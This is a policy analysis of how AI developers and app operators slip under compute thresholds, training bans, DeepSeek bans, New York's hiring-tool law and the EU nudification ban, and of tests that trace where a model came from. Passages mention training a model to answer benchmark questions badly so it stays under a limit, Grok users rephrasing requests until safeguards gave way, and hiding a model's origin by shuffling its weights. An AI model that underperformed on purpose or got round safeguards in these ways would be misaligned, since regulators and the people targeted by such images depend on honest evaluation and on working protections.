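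The tenfold figure for reuse looks high. It rests partly on evidence that student models can be about ten times smaller than their teachers, but those students don't necessarily perform as well. Other evidence comes from reinforcement-learning agents that learned from earlier agents, and may have little relevance to language models. The comparison of distilled and ordinary models at equal performance found a saving of 60%, or a factor of 2.5. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that researchers did not design the underlying experiments to measure such savings.

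Their other proposal for distillation would cover the student model whenever the teacher model is above the threshold, so it needs no conversion factor. It resembles the clause that New York dropped, except that New York's version also required the student to have similar capabilities.

The correction for inference is the most ambitious. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 operations for each token it produces. If its developer lets it use a thousand times more, 10^14, Pistillo and Villalobos treat the increase as equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in training compute. The adjusted total is 10^26 FLOP, well over the EU's threshold.

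They doubt that many developers would use heavier inference to get under a threshold, because they would pay for it every time someone used the model. Their figures allow a rough check. Training with 10^24 instead of 10^26 FLOP saves about 10^26 operations. The larger model would need about 10^12 operations per token, and the smaller one would need nearly 10^14 more. The extra inference would cancel the saving after about a trillion tokens, which a popular chatbot can produce in days. A small group using the model for one dangerous project would never get near a trillion, so heavier inference would be a practical way for it to get unusual ability out of a model that the law treats as minor.

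Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

Newer work mostly confirms the problem but does not agree on a correction. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that adding inference to the legal total would face serious problems. It suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from heavy inference. It also notes that many techniques stop helping once a user adds more than a certain amount of compute. A second threshold would be simpler to apply than an exchange rate between training and inference. But leading developers now routinely train their models to reason at length, so in practice the lower threshold would replace the higher one for most leading models.

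By September 2026, *Beyond Training* described the claim that training compute determines ability as "empirically false at the frontier". It proposes regulating the use of models as well as their training. The survey covers twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, and finds that cloud and AI companies already have commercial technology for fifteen of them. But it rates none as adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. Anyone who can fine-tune a model may also be able to remove controls built into it. Regulating inference would also bring officials much closer to what individual users type, which would reduce their privacy.

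### A failing proxy or a cheap filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has made the broadest case against compute thresholds. According to *Beyond Training*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always bring more risk. If so, moving the threshold cannot solve the problem, because no level would be correct.

Ball argues that a compute threshold fails whether regulators raise it or leave it fixed. If they keep raising it to match the largest models, it covers only the biggest companies, which already test their models, while smaller developers soon reach the same ability with less compute. A threshold left at 10^26 FLOP eventually covers much of the industry. Epoch projects more than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, which supports Ball's second point.

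Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defended compute thresholds in a 2024 paper, accept that compute is a crude measure. They would use it as a first filter to decide which models need closer tests, and those tests would determine what precautions a model needs. The filter is easy to apply and spares the great majority of developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that a threshold can trigger an audit before training starts. It also suggests making access to the newest chips conditional on joining the regulatory scheme, which would give developers a reason to accept the duties openly.

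Hooker's objection is strong against treating 10^25 FLOP as a measurement of danger, but much weaker against Heim and Koessler's use of it. Any alternative has to work before a model exists, and nobody has a good one. Even Ball would allow reporting requirements for the largest training runs, and objects mainly to basing heavier regulation on a compute threshold.

The models a threshold misses are a more serious problem for its defenders than the harmless ones it catches. Needless reports on a few harmless models waste some money, but a distilled model, or one that relies heavily on reasoning, may fall below the threshold and get no official attention at all. The Commission can designate such a model individually if it finds out in time, but California's officials have no such power under SB 53.

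## Proposed bans on training above a set size

SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act all let a developer that meets its legal duties train a model of any size. The battery-cage rule, by contrast, was a ban, and its closest counterparts in AI are proposals that no country has adopted.

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which has more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused.

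The letter didn't say how to measure a model's power. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier without disclosing its parameter count or training compute, so rivals had no figure to stay under. It was also unclear whether a model that wrote better code than GPT-4 but knew less law would count as more powerful, or whether GPT-4 itself would after another month of training. Because the letter set no number, no laboratory could stop just short of one. But each laboratory could judge for itself whether its next model was more powerful than GPT-4, and it couldn't be sure until it had trained the model. This standard may be good enough for a voluntary pause, but not for a law.

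### PauseAI's three limits

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) defined a model as more powerful than GPT-4 if it had more than 10^12 parameters, took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or was likely to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Under its proposal, developers could train such a model only if they could guarantee its safety. Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, which would put GPT-4 itself over the compute limit.

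In February 2025 PauseAI (2025) replaced the vague third test with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4. The group has kept revising other parts of its plan, and the version in PauseAI (2026) would let a large enough coalition of countries veto the release of even a safe superhuman system.

A model that exceeds any one of the three limits is covered, but the parameter and compute limits pick out very different models. Take a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, and train it on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1. It reaches the compute limit at:

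10^25 ÷ (6 × 15 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^11 parameters

If a ban applied at 10^12 parameters or 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a dense model one parameter below the first limit could train on only 1.7 trillion tokens before it reached the second. That is fewer than two tokens per parameter, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was trained on nearly 40. A developer would therefore gain nothing by stopping one parameter short, because it would reach the compute limit first.

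Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they can be very large and still need little compute to train.

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Training compute | Over 10^12 parameters? | Over 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | all | 3.8 × 10^25 | no | yes |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10^24 | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | no | no |

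Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is about 4% over the limit of 10^12 parameters. Most of its parameters are in 384 blocks called experts, and it uses eight of them for each token. With 368 experts, it would have been just under the limit, needed the same training compute and probably been almost as capable. That version would be close to the "slightly modified" product in the popular hen story.

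The benchmark limit would still have covered that version, since Moonshot and DeepSeek both reported MMLU scores above 86%. It would also cover a good distilled model, however little compute its training took. Training in stages wouldn't get a developer around PauseAI's compute limit, which applies to the model and not to a single run.

But a benchmark score is easier to adjust than a parameter count. Meta published two MMLU scores for Llama 3.1 70B: 83.6% when testers showed it five sample questions first, and 86.0% when it could reason step by step. A developer near the limit would prefer the first method, and could also train the model to answer some questions badly.

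The limit would also cover smaller and smaller models. In December 2024 Microsoft reported a score of 84.8% on the MMLU benchmark for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters and took less than 10^24 FLOP to train.

PauseAI also wants to require an international agency's approval for training runs above a much lower size, and suggests one billion parameters. A developer just under all three limits would still need approval, so it would gain less by redesigning its model to stay under them.

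### A treaty with compute caps

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to cause human extinction if companies build it with today's methods. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for the United States and China to lead. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and would also prohibit using more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. Smaller runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval.

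*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that the institute would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure them before training. The institute's researchers admit that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, and they call their own threshold a gamble. They set it below the compute used to train leading models, partly because the compute needed for a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. If the treaty took two years to come into force, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would by then produce a model as capable as one that takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP today.

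The draft has no parameter limit, so a sparse model could be any size as long as its training stayed under the compute caps. A more serious weakness is that the articles on training cap each run separately, not the total across runs. A developer could train a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and then run nine more rounds of 9 × 10^22 each. Every run would comply, but the total would be 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the main cap.

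Other parts of the draft would make this difficult. All ten runs are above 10^22, so American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve each one in writing, and could refuse. Developers could use only training methods on an approved list, and the draft also restricts research into methods designed to get around the caps. The approval requirements resemble the Swiss approval of henhouses.

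The protection depends on inspectors doing their job. Another version, *Article IV* on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, a book by two of the institute's leaders, treats 30 days without a reply as approval unless the agency asks for more time. An overworked agency could let a staged plan through without examining it.

Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval under the draft, and a hundred runs just under that limit would total almost 10^24 FLOP. But the draft would also require owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so a hundred such runs on one cluster of that size would take about two years.

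The proposal would let people keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, whereas the hen directive set an end date for existing battery cages. But companies could do little further training on those models. For Llama 3.1 405B, the cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training is about 0.3% of the original compute. Under the European Commission's guidelines, another company can add a third of the original compute before it takes on any duties.

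### Banning the outcome

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which contains no numerical threshold. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. An introductory note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute now counts more than 134,000 signatures.

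A developer couldn't avoid this ban by removing parameters or making a model sparse, because the ban depends only on the system's abilities. But if a company reached superintelligence after twenty rounds of training, the statement gives no way to tell which round it should have skipped. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz read the statement as forbidding any step with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. He thought at the time that a reasonable version of the ban would hardly affect AI development for the next few years.

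In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025), the lawyer Katalina Hernandez argues that a ban defined by its outcome, such as a ban on any AI that leads to human extinction, can't be applied until it is too late. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most things people can.) Other laws apply before harm occurs. Under European data-protection law, for example, regulators can fine a company for poor security even if nobody has stolen any data.

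Hernandez wants an AGI ban to work like nuclear agreements, which set limits on specific precursors, such as 8 kg of plutonium. The AI equivalents might be a system's ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources or systematically deceive people. If campaigners don't define such precursors, Hernandez expects politicians to limit compute instead, because it is easy to measure, and expects company lawyers to find ways around that limit.

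The argument is logically too strong, since a law can forbid creating a risk before any harm occurs, and most proposals do this. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that *could* plan and carry out humanity's destruction, and their draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the compute caps without permission is trying to build it. But the argument is sound in practice, because without such a presumption a regulator would have to prove what an unfinished system would be able to do.

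In an earlier essay, *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, TsviBT asked whether vague definitions are really a problem, since courts already decide murder cases by judging the killer's intent. TsviBT also thought that even a ban people could evade would slow AGI research, because researchers like to publish and to feel that society approves of their work. Hernandez replies that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial but might not survive a mistake about AGI. Hernandez also expects an AGI ban to carry fines instead of prison sentences, so companies might treat it like tax law and find legal ways to avoid most of it.

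### Too strict or too loose

Limits on measurable precursors, such as training compute, are also hard to set at the right level. A PauseAI supporter who replied to the Substack version of Hernandez's article said the group's limits might be far too strict, if superintelligence needs a hundred times more compute, or far too loose, if better methods soon let someone train it on a desktop computer. The supporter would err on the strict side. Another reader suggested starting with a broad ban and narrowing it as knowledge improves.

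*AI breakout time* gives another reason to set the limit low. Existing models help researchers build the next ones, so the more capable AI already is when a pause begins, the less time a violator needs to build a dangerous system.

A third reader cited the American assault-weapons ban of 1994 as a warning. The ban identified many of the guns it covered by military-style features, some mostly cosmetic, but left powerful hunting rifles legal. Gunmakers removed the listed features and kept selling similar rifles. The features were precisely defined but had too little to do with the harm.

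A reader in Tokyo preferred less precise rules. In that reader's experience, Japan's tax authority keeps some rules ambiguous, publishes answers to companies' questions, and still penalises anyone who exploits a gap in bad faith. An AI regulator could do the same, but companies would have to trust it a great deal. California's egg farmers waited years for such answers about Proposition 2.

Hernandez's own examples of precursors are capabilities, which aren't known before training starts. MIRI chose compute for this reason. A ban on self-copying could stop a company from releasing a model that can copy itself, or from training it further, but not from creating it. Of the measures discussed here, only parameters and compute are known in advance, and Hernandez considers compute too easy to get around.

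A bill in the US Congress shows how hard it is to write precursors to superintelligence into law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could "easily" modify to do so. It would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists some of these characteristics, including the capacity to deceive humans and to help design biological weapons.

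None of the banned traits that Roll Call lists has a set measurement, and current chatbots can already deceive people. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the bill also bans the capacity to automate AI research, which its sponsors said existing models have. If courts read the bill literally, it would ban today's leading models, even if their developers were nowhere near superintelligence.

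The bill would also pause "advanced" AI development until a new department had written safety rules. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the department's head could define "advanced" and adjust the threshold as technology changed. That would let officials respond quickly to redesigned models. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January.

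### "Substantially similar" drugs

American drug law banned drugs by chemical name, so in the early 1980s underground chemists altered the fentanyl molecule to make opioids that the law did not name. Congress responded with the Federal Analogue Act of 1986, which tries to ban whole families of drugs.

Under the Act, prosecutors can treat an unlisted substance as a banned drug if it passes two tests. Its chemical structure must be "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two strictest legal categories. It must also have a substantially similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or the seller must claim or intend that it does. The Act applies only to substances meant for human consumption.

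Prosecutors have used the Act against many new drugs, including stimulants that dealers sold as "bath salts" and labelled "not for human consumption". A jury convicted one such seller, Stephen McFadden, despite the label. But in 2015 the Supreme Court sent the case back because the jury instructions had not required enough proof of what McFadden knew. Prosecutors must prove that a seller knew the substance was illegal, or knew the features that make it an analogue.

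The structure test has caused the most trouble. Chemists have no agreed way to measure how similar two molecules are, and a small change can greatly alter a drug's effect. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal judge in Colorado heard experts disagree about alphaethyltryptamine and ruled that the Act was too vague to apply to it. Most courts, however, have upheld the Act and left the question of similarity to juries. A seller may therefore learn only at trial whether a substance is illegal, and two juries can disagree about the same substance.

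The government later adopted a more exact definition for fentanyl. In 2018 it temporarily banned all compounds that differ from fentanyl by one or more of five listed kinds of chemical change, and Congress made the ban permanent in 2025. This rule removes the need to argue about similarity, though it may also ban some harmless compounds.

A law against AI models "substantially similar" to a banned one would work well for some copies. Investigators could identify a fine-tuned model by comparing its parameters with the original's. But a distilled model may share no parameters with the original, so investigators could detect it only by testing its abilities, which is at least much easier to do with software than with people.

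The larger obstacle is that the Analogue Act compares each new substance with a drug already on the list. A ban on superintelligence would have no existing system to use for comparison, because it is meant to prevent the first one from being built. The approach is better suited to a freeze at the level of an existing model, as in the 2023 letter, though people could still argue about what counts as similar.

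### What a developer gains by staying below the line

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP that would earn $500 million, while a version just under 10^24 would earn $400 million. (These figures are invented and leave out the cost of training.) If crossing 10^24 triggers duties that cost $5 million to meet, the developer still earns $495 million from the larger model. It would shrink the model only if doing so reduced its earnings by less than $5 million.

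If crossing 10^24 is illegal, the developer can't lawfully earn anything from the larger model. The smaller version is therefore worth the full $400 million to the developer, which could reasonably spend much of that on redesign, lawyers and lobbying. Nvidia was in roughly this position in China.

A ban should also cause more bunching, because it gives everyone who had planned a larger model a reason to stop just below the limit, not only those who had planned to exceed it slightly. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for limits below the existing maximum. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, and the major navies then built many cruisers of about that size.

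Once all developers are at the same cap, they compete mainly by getting more capability from the same compute. This is a strong reason for the treaty's most controversial part, its restrictions on research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no alternative, since capabilities would otherwise keep rising under the cap.

A ban also makes secret violations more profitable, so it needs heavier penalties than a threshold that only triggers duties. The Sanders-Casar bill includes prison sentences of up to 20 years, according to Wilkins.

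A good permitted substitute, such as the enriched cage for egg farmers, weakens all these incentives. The treaty would let people keep using existing AI models, which might satisfy many customers. But a company whose investors expect a much better model next year would have no comparable substitute.

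## Rules that name a model or a use

A compute limit applies to any model, whoever made it, but some rules name one company's model or a particular use of AI. Retraining the model with less compute doesn't avoid such a rule, but renaming it, letting another company run it or describing its purpose differently might. Government bans on the Chinese company DeepSeek, a New York City law on hiring software and the EU's new ban on "nudification" apps all raise this problem.

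### What the DeepSeek bans forbid

DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within weeks governments began to ban the company's products from official devices. DeepSeek runs a chatbot app and a website, and it sells access through an application programming interface (API), which lets another firm's software send questions to DeepSeek's servers. It also publishes the parameters of its models, often called weights, so anybody can run a copy without contacting DeepSeek.

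The narrowest bans cover only the app. New York's February 2025 ban applies to DeepSeek's "AI application" on state-managed devices and networks, according to LexBlog. Senator Jacky Rosen's bill in the U.S. Senate, the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*, would also cover "any successor application or service", but only if it came from High Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, or a company High Flyer owns. Arguably, neither measure would cover a civil servant who downloaded DeepSeek's weights and ran them on an office computer.

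The Czech rules cover DeepSeek as a company. *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025), from the Czech cybersecurity agency NÚKIB, applies to apps, websites and APIs from DeepSeek or any "predecessor, successor, parent, subsidiary or affiliated" company. NÚKIB (2025) also announced that the government had banned the same products from state-owned devices. Both texts exempt DeepSeek's open models if an office runs them locally and they can't communicate with DeepSeek's servers. The Victorian Government's *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services* has a similar exemption, but covers anything DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly". The South Australian Government's *SACSF Ruling 4* (2025) uses the same definition as Victoria's.

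The exemption is a permitted substitute that addresses NÚKIB's main worry, that DeepSeek stores users' data in China, where the authorities can read it. A model on a ministry's own server sends nothing to China. NÚKIB also complains that DeepSeek's products censor their answers about Tiananmen Square and promote the Communist Party's position on Taiwan. The exemption may not fix this, because a local copy may give the same answers, but NÚKIB mentions it only as background.

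The Czech exemption requires the model's "entire source code" to be public. DeepSeek published R1's weights and the code to run them, but not its training data. A strict reader could conclude that the exemption covers no DeepSeek model, though the officials surely meant it to cover the open-weight ones.

The Pentagon's ban has no exemption for local copies. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, bans "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence" developed by DeepSeek, High Flyer, or any company that High Flyer funds, supports or owns at least 20% of. Contractors may not use such AI in their work for the Pentagon either. The law firm Freshfields warns that the scope of "successor" is unclear. It could mean DeepSeek's next model, or it could include another company's improved version of the current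 one. A provision for the intelligence agencies, also in AGORA, covers only the DeepSeek application and its successors.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) came closest to dealing with other companies' versions of DeepSeek. Its order to federal civilian agencies includes "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order is dated 24 July 2026 but became public only in October, according to Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026). Private firms and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

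Kansas named both the model and its owner. The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Substitute for House Bill No. 2313* (2025) covers the model "commonly referred to as DeepSeek", any model the company or its successors own or control, and any model controlled by a "country of concern" such as China. Legislators first wanted to forbid state agencies to install any application that lets users reach such a model, but they dropped that provision, as Startland News' *Kansas legislation banning DeepSeek passes to state Senate after swell of support* (2025) reports. Dropping it was wise, because it would have stopped agencies from installing web browsers.

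The Queensland Government's *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy* (2025), which covered a single company, took effect in February 2025. Later that month, a general policy on restricted products replaced it.

### The same weights from other companies

Within two weeks of R1's release, Microsoft and Amazon were offering it from their own data centres, so customers could use the same model without sending their questions to DeepSeek.

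Perplexity, an American search company, also modified R1. Its *R1 1776* describes a version that the company trained further to remove Chinese censorship and named after the year of American independence. Perplexity tested this version on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, using human reviewers and other models to judge whether its answers to sensitive questions were evasive.

Distilled versions are further from the original. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on R1's answers, starting from the weights of Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The Pentagon's wording covers these models because DeepSeek developed them, even though Meta did most of the work of training the Llama versions. Other groups did the same without DeepSeek's involvement. The Open Thoughts project, for example, fine-tuned Qwen on R1's answers to make its OpenThinker models.

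The best-documented product with a new name was built on a different Chinese model, Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5. In March 2026 Cursor, an American coding tool, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that a developer called Fynn discovered this within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a monitoring program and reading the model's identifier.

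Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi. Its vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as Moonshot's, or about nine times the European Commission's one-third threshold for modified models. Composer 2 was therefore much more than a relabelled Kimi, although customers might have wanted Cursor's announcement to mention the base model.

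The wording of five of the bans gives roughly these answers for each product:

| Product | Pentagon | DHS | Kansas | Czech Republic | Victoria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app | covered | covered | covered | covered | covered |
| R1 on an agency's own server | covered | covered | covered | exempt | exempt |
| R1 hosted by an American firm | covered | covered | covered | probably not | probably |
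| R1 1776, hosted by Perplexity | probably | covered | unclear | probably not | unclear |
| OpenThinker | unclear | unclear | probably not | no | probably not |
| Composer 2 | no | no | probably not | no | no |

Victoria exempts a model only if it is on a government system. R1 in Microsoft's cloud therefore doesn't qualify, and Victoria would probably count it as something DeepSeek supplies indirectly. The Czech texts cover only what DeepSeek or a related company provides, so Microsoft's service doesn't need an exemption. Kansas would have to decide whether people still "commonly" call R1 1776 DeepSeek. DHS avoids that question because its rule depends on what the developer used, but it must decide whether training a model on R1's answers counts as using a DeepSeek "implementation".

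Composer 2 falls outside the bans because they name a different company. The Pentagon can extend its ban to any developer based in China, but only if the Secretary of Defense issues guidance doing so. Even then, Cursor could argue that it developed Composer 2 itself.

Whether these changes count as avoidance depends on the purpose of the ban. If the purpose is to keep data out of China, a government office achieves it by moving from DeepSeek's app to Microsoft's copy of R1. If officials fear that the weights contain hidden flaws or political bias, changing the host doesn't address that. Further training such as Perplexity's may remove some of the bias, but it is hard to show that it has removed all of it.

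In April 2026, two committees of the House of Representatives began investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. They asked Airbnb and Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, how they had chosen theirs, according to letters seen by Jones (2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). They later also wrote to DoorDash and said they were examining how companies repackage Chinese models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). In their November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the committees concluded that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can download a model once, rename it and pass it on inside other products. They compared this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove, though that equipment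 could be physically found on cell towers.

The Trump administration has considered making companies such as Airbnb say on their websites that they use Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Airbnb could comply, because it knows that its customer-service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. A company that bought Composer 2 in its first hours on sale would not have known that it had a Chinese model to disclose.

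### Hiring software and the employer's own judgement

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" and does not name any product. These employers must have the tool independently audited for bias, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

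The law applies only if the employer uses the tool's score or recommendation to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In its regulations, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed this to employers that rely on the tool's output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

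Suppose an employer ranks applicants by giving 40% of the weight to a software score, 30% to experience and 30% to an interview. The score has the most weight, so the employer needs an audit. If the employer weights all three equally, the score no longer outweighs the others and no audit is needed, though the software is the same and most applicants' positions would barely change. If its recruiters have never written down any weights, the employer might not need to change them, because a manager can say, perhaps sincerely, that the score is one factor among many.

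In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were following the law. Their 155 student investigators searched 391 employers' websites as a job applicant would, and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates about a tool.

Eighteen of the 391 employers, or under 5%, had posted audits, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody outside the companies knows how many of them the law covers. The rate would be about 9% if half of the 391 used covered tools, and 100% if only those 18 did. An employer with no audit on its website may use no such software, may have decided that its software doesn't "substantially assist" anyone, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since the absence of a posting doesn't show whether an employer complied.

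The default in New York's law makes this worse, because an employer that posts nothing looks exempt. That employer also avoids publishing figures that a rejected applicant could use in a discrimination suit, and the fine for a first violation is at most $500. Under the EU's egg-labeling rules, by contrast, an egg with no approved name counted as a cage egg, so producers lost money by leaving the name off.

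*Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, found at least 17 potential cases of non-compliance among 32 companies. The city department had reviewed the same companies and found one. The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in about two years, and when the auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, staff sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

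Those 17 are only potential cases for the same reason that Wright and colleagues could not calculate a compliance rate. But the gap between one and 17 suggests that the department wasn't looking hard, and better enforcement would help even under the current definition. A simple change to the law would help more. The city could require every employer that uses scoring software to file a short statement of how it uses the score, even if the employer thinks it is exempt. An employer could still lie, but making a false statement to the city is riskier than saying nothing.

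### Undressing apps and general image tools

A nudification app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a realistic nude image of them. The EU's ban on such apps began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers AI systems that produce sexual abuse images of children, or realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's consent.

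If the ban depended only on an app's purpose, an operator could avoid it by calling its product an art generator. Under the political agreement that the European Parliament and national governments reached in May 2026, a company may not sell a system for the purpose of making such images. It also may not sell a system that can make them unless it has taken reasonable measures to prevent this. People who use a system to make such images also break the rule.

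The second part matters because of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got Grok to undress women in photographs on a very large scale. Nobody had sold Grok as a nudification app, so a rule about purpose alone would probably have missed it. The EU's wording allows a general image tool to stay on the market only if it has safeguards.

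This moves the argument from the app's description to its safeguards. "Reasonable" is an open standard that will be hard to apply to a tool that blocks a plain request but fulfils it after the user has rephrased it twenty times. It will be even harder to apply to open-weight image models, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. But anyone who turns such a model into an undressing app and offers it in the EU is supplying a system for a banned purpose, so the ban covers the app's operator whatever the original developer did.

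By 5 December the ban had applied for only three days, too short to show how operators will respond. But app stores have banned sexual content for years, and there are well-documented cases of developers getting around those bans by describing their apps as something else. In 2024 the news site 404 Media found apps that were listed in Apple's store as ordinary image generators but advertised on Instagram as a way to undress women. Apple removed several of them after 404 Media sent it the links.

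In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, reported finding 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress people in photographs. Apple removed 28, then restored two after their developers submitted new versions. A shopper couldn't tell from the store page whether those developers had removed the feature or only the wording that revealed it.

Operators have also disguised their business from banks. The Guardian reported in 2024 that payments to ClothOff, one of the best-known undressing services, went through a London company that claimed to sell products for design projects. Only the payment firms got this false description, as ClothOff's public description was accurate.

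There is less evidence that operators renamed their sites after earlier legal action. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 undressing websites in 2024 under existing state and federal law, and by the following summer ten of the sites were offline or no longer reachable from California. In 2025 a company behind several widely used services blocked Australian users after a warning from the country's online-safety regulator. These operators seem to have left the market, though a site that came back under a new name and owner would be easy to miss.

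### Telling a new product from a new label

The companies in these cases changed different things, and each kind of change needs its own evidence. Perplexity changed the product at least a little, Microsoft changed who ran the model, and an undressing app that calls itself an art generator has changed only its label.

A label is the easiest to check. If a regulator can get both files, it can calculate a hash of each, a short string of characters that depends on every bit of the file. Matching hashes mean the files are identical. But altering a single parameter changes the hash completely, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the models differ in any important way. When the regulator can't get the files, it has to test what the product does. For an undressing app, an inspector can submit a photograph of a consenting colleague. In most countries, inspectors can't lawfully run this kind of test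 for sexual images of children, so Britain proposed in 2025 to let authorised testers do it.

A change of operator shows up in contracts, hosting bills and network traffic. Traffic exposed Composer 2, but Fynn was lucky, because the identifier he found was itself a label that Cursor could have replaced with any other text before launch.

To prove that one model derives from another, it is best to compare their weights. Developers usually start training from random numbers, so two models that were trained separately should have unrelated parameters. Cosine similarity is a common way to measure this. It is 1 for two identical lists of numbers and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For two random lists of length *n*, it typically differs from zero by only about:

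1 ÷ √*n*

For a million parameters that is 0.001. Ordinary fine-tuning changes parameters so little that the similarity stays near 1, a value that can't plausibly occur by chance.

Someone could try to hide a model's origin by shuffling its internal units. The model would give the same answers, but its parameters would be in a different order, so the simple comparison would fail. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that matches up the corresponding units first, so it still works after shuffling. The test could also identify which parts of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had reused in a smaller model.

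Regulators often can't see a model's weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a way to test whether one model derives from another by comparing their answers instead. The test gives the same prompts to the suspected copy, its suspected parent and a set of unrelated models, and counts how often the suspected copy produces the same next word as each of the others. If it agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any unrelated model, the test flags it as a derivative. On more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the models flagged were derivatives, and the test found 80 to 90% of all derivatives.

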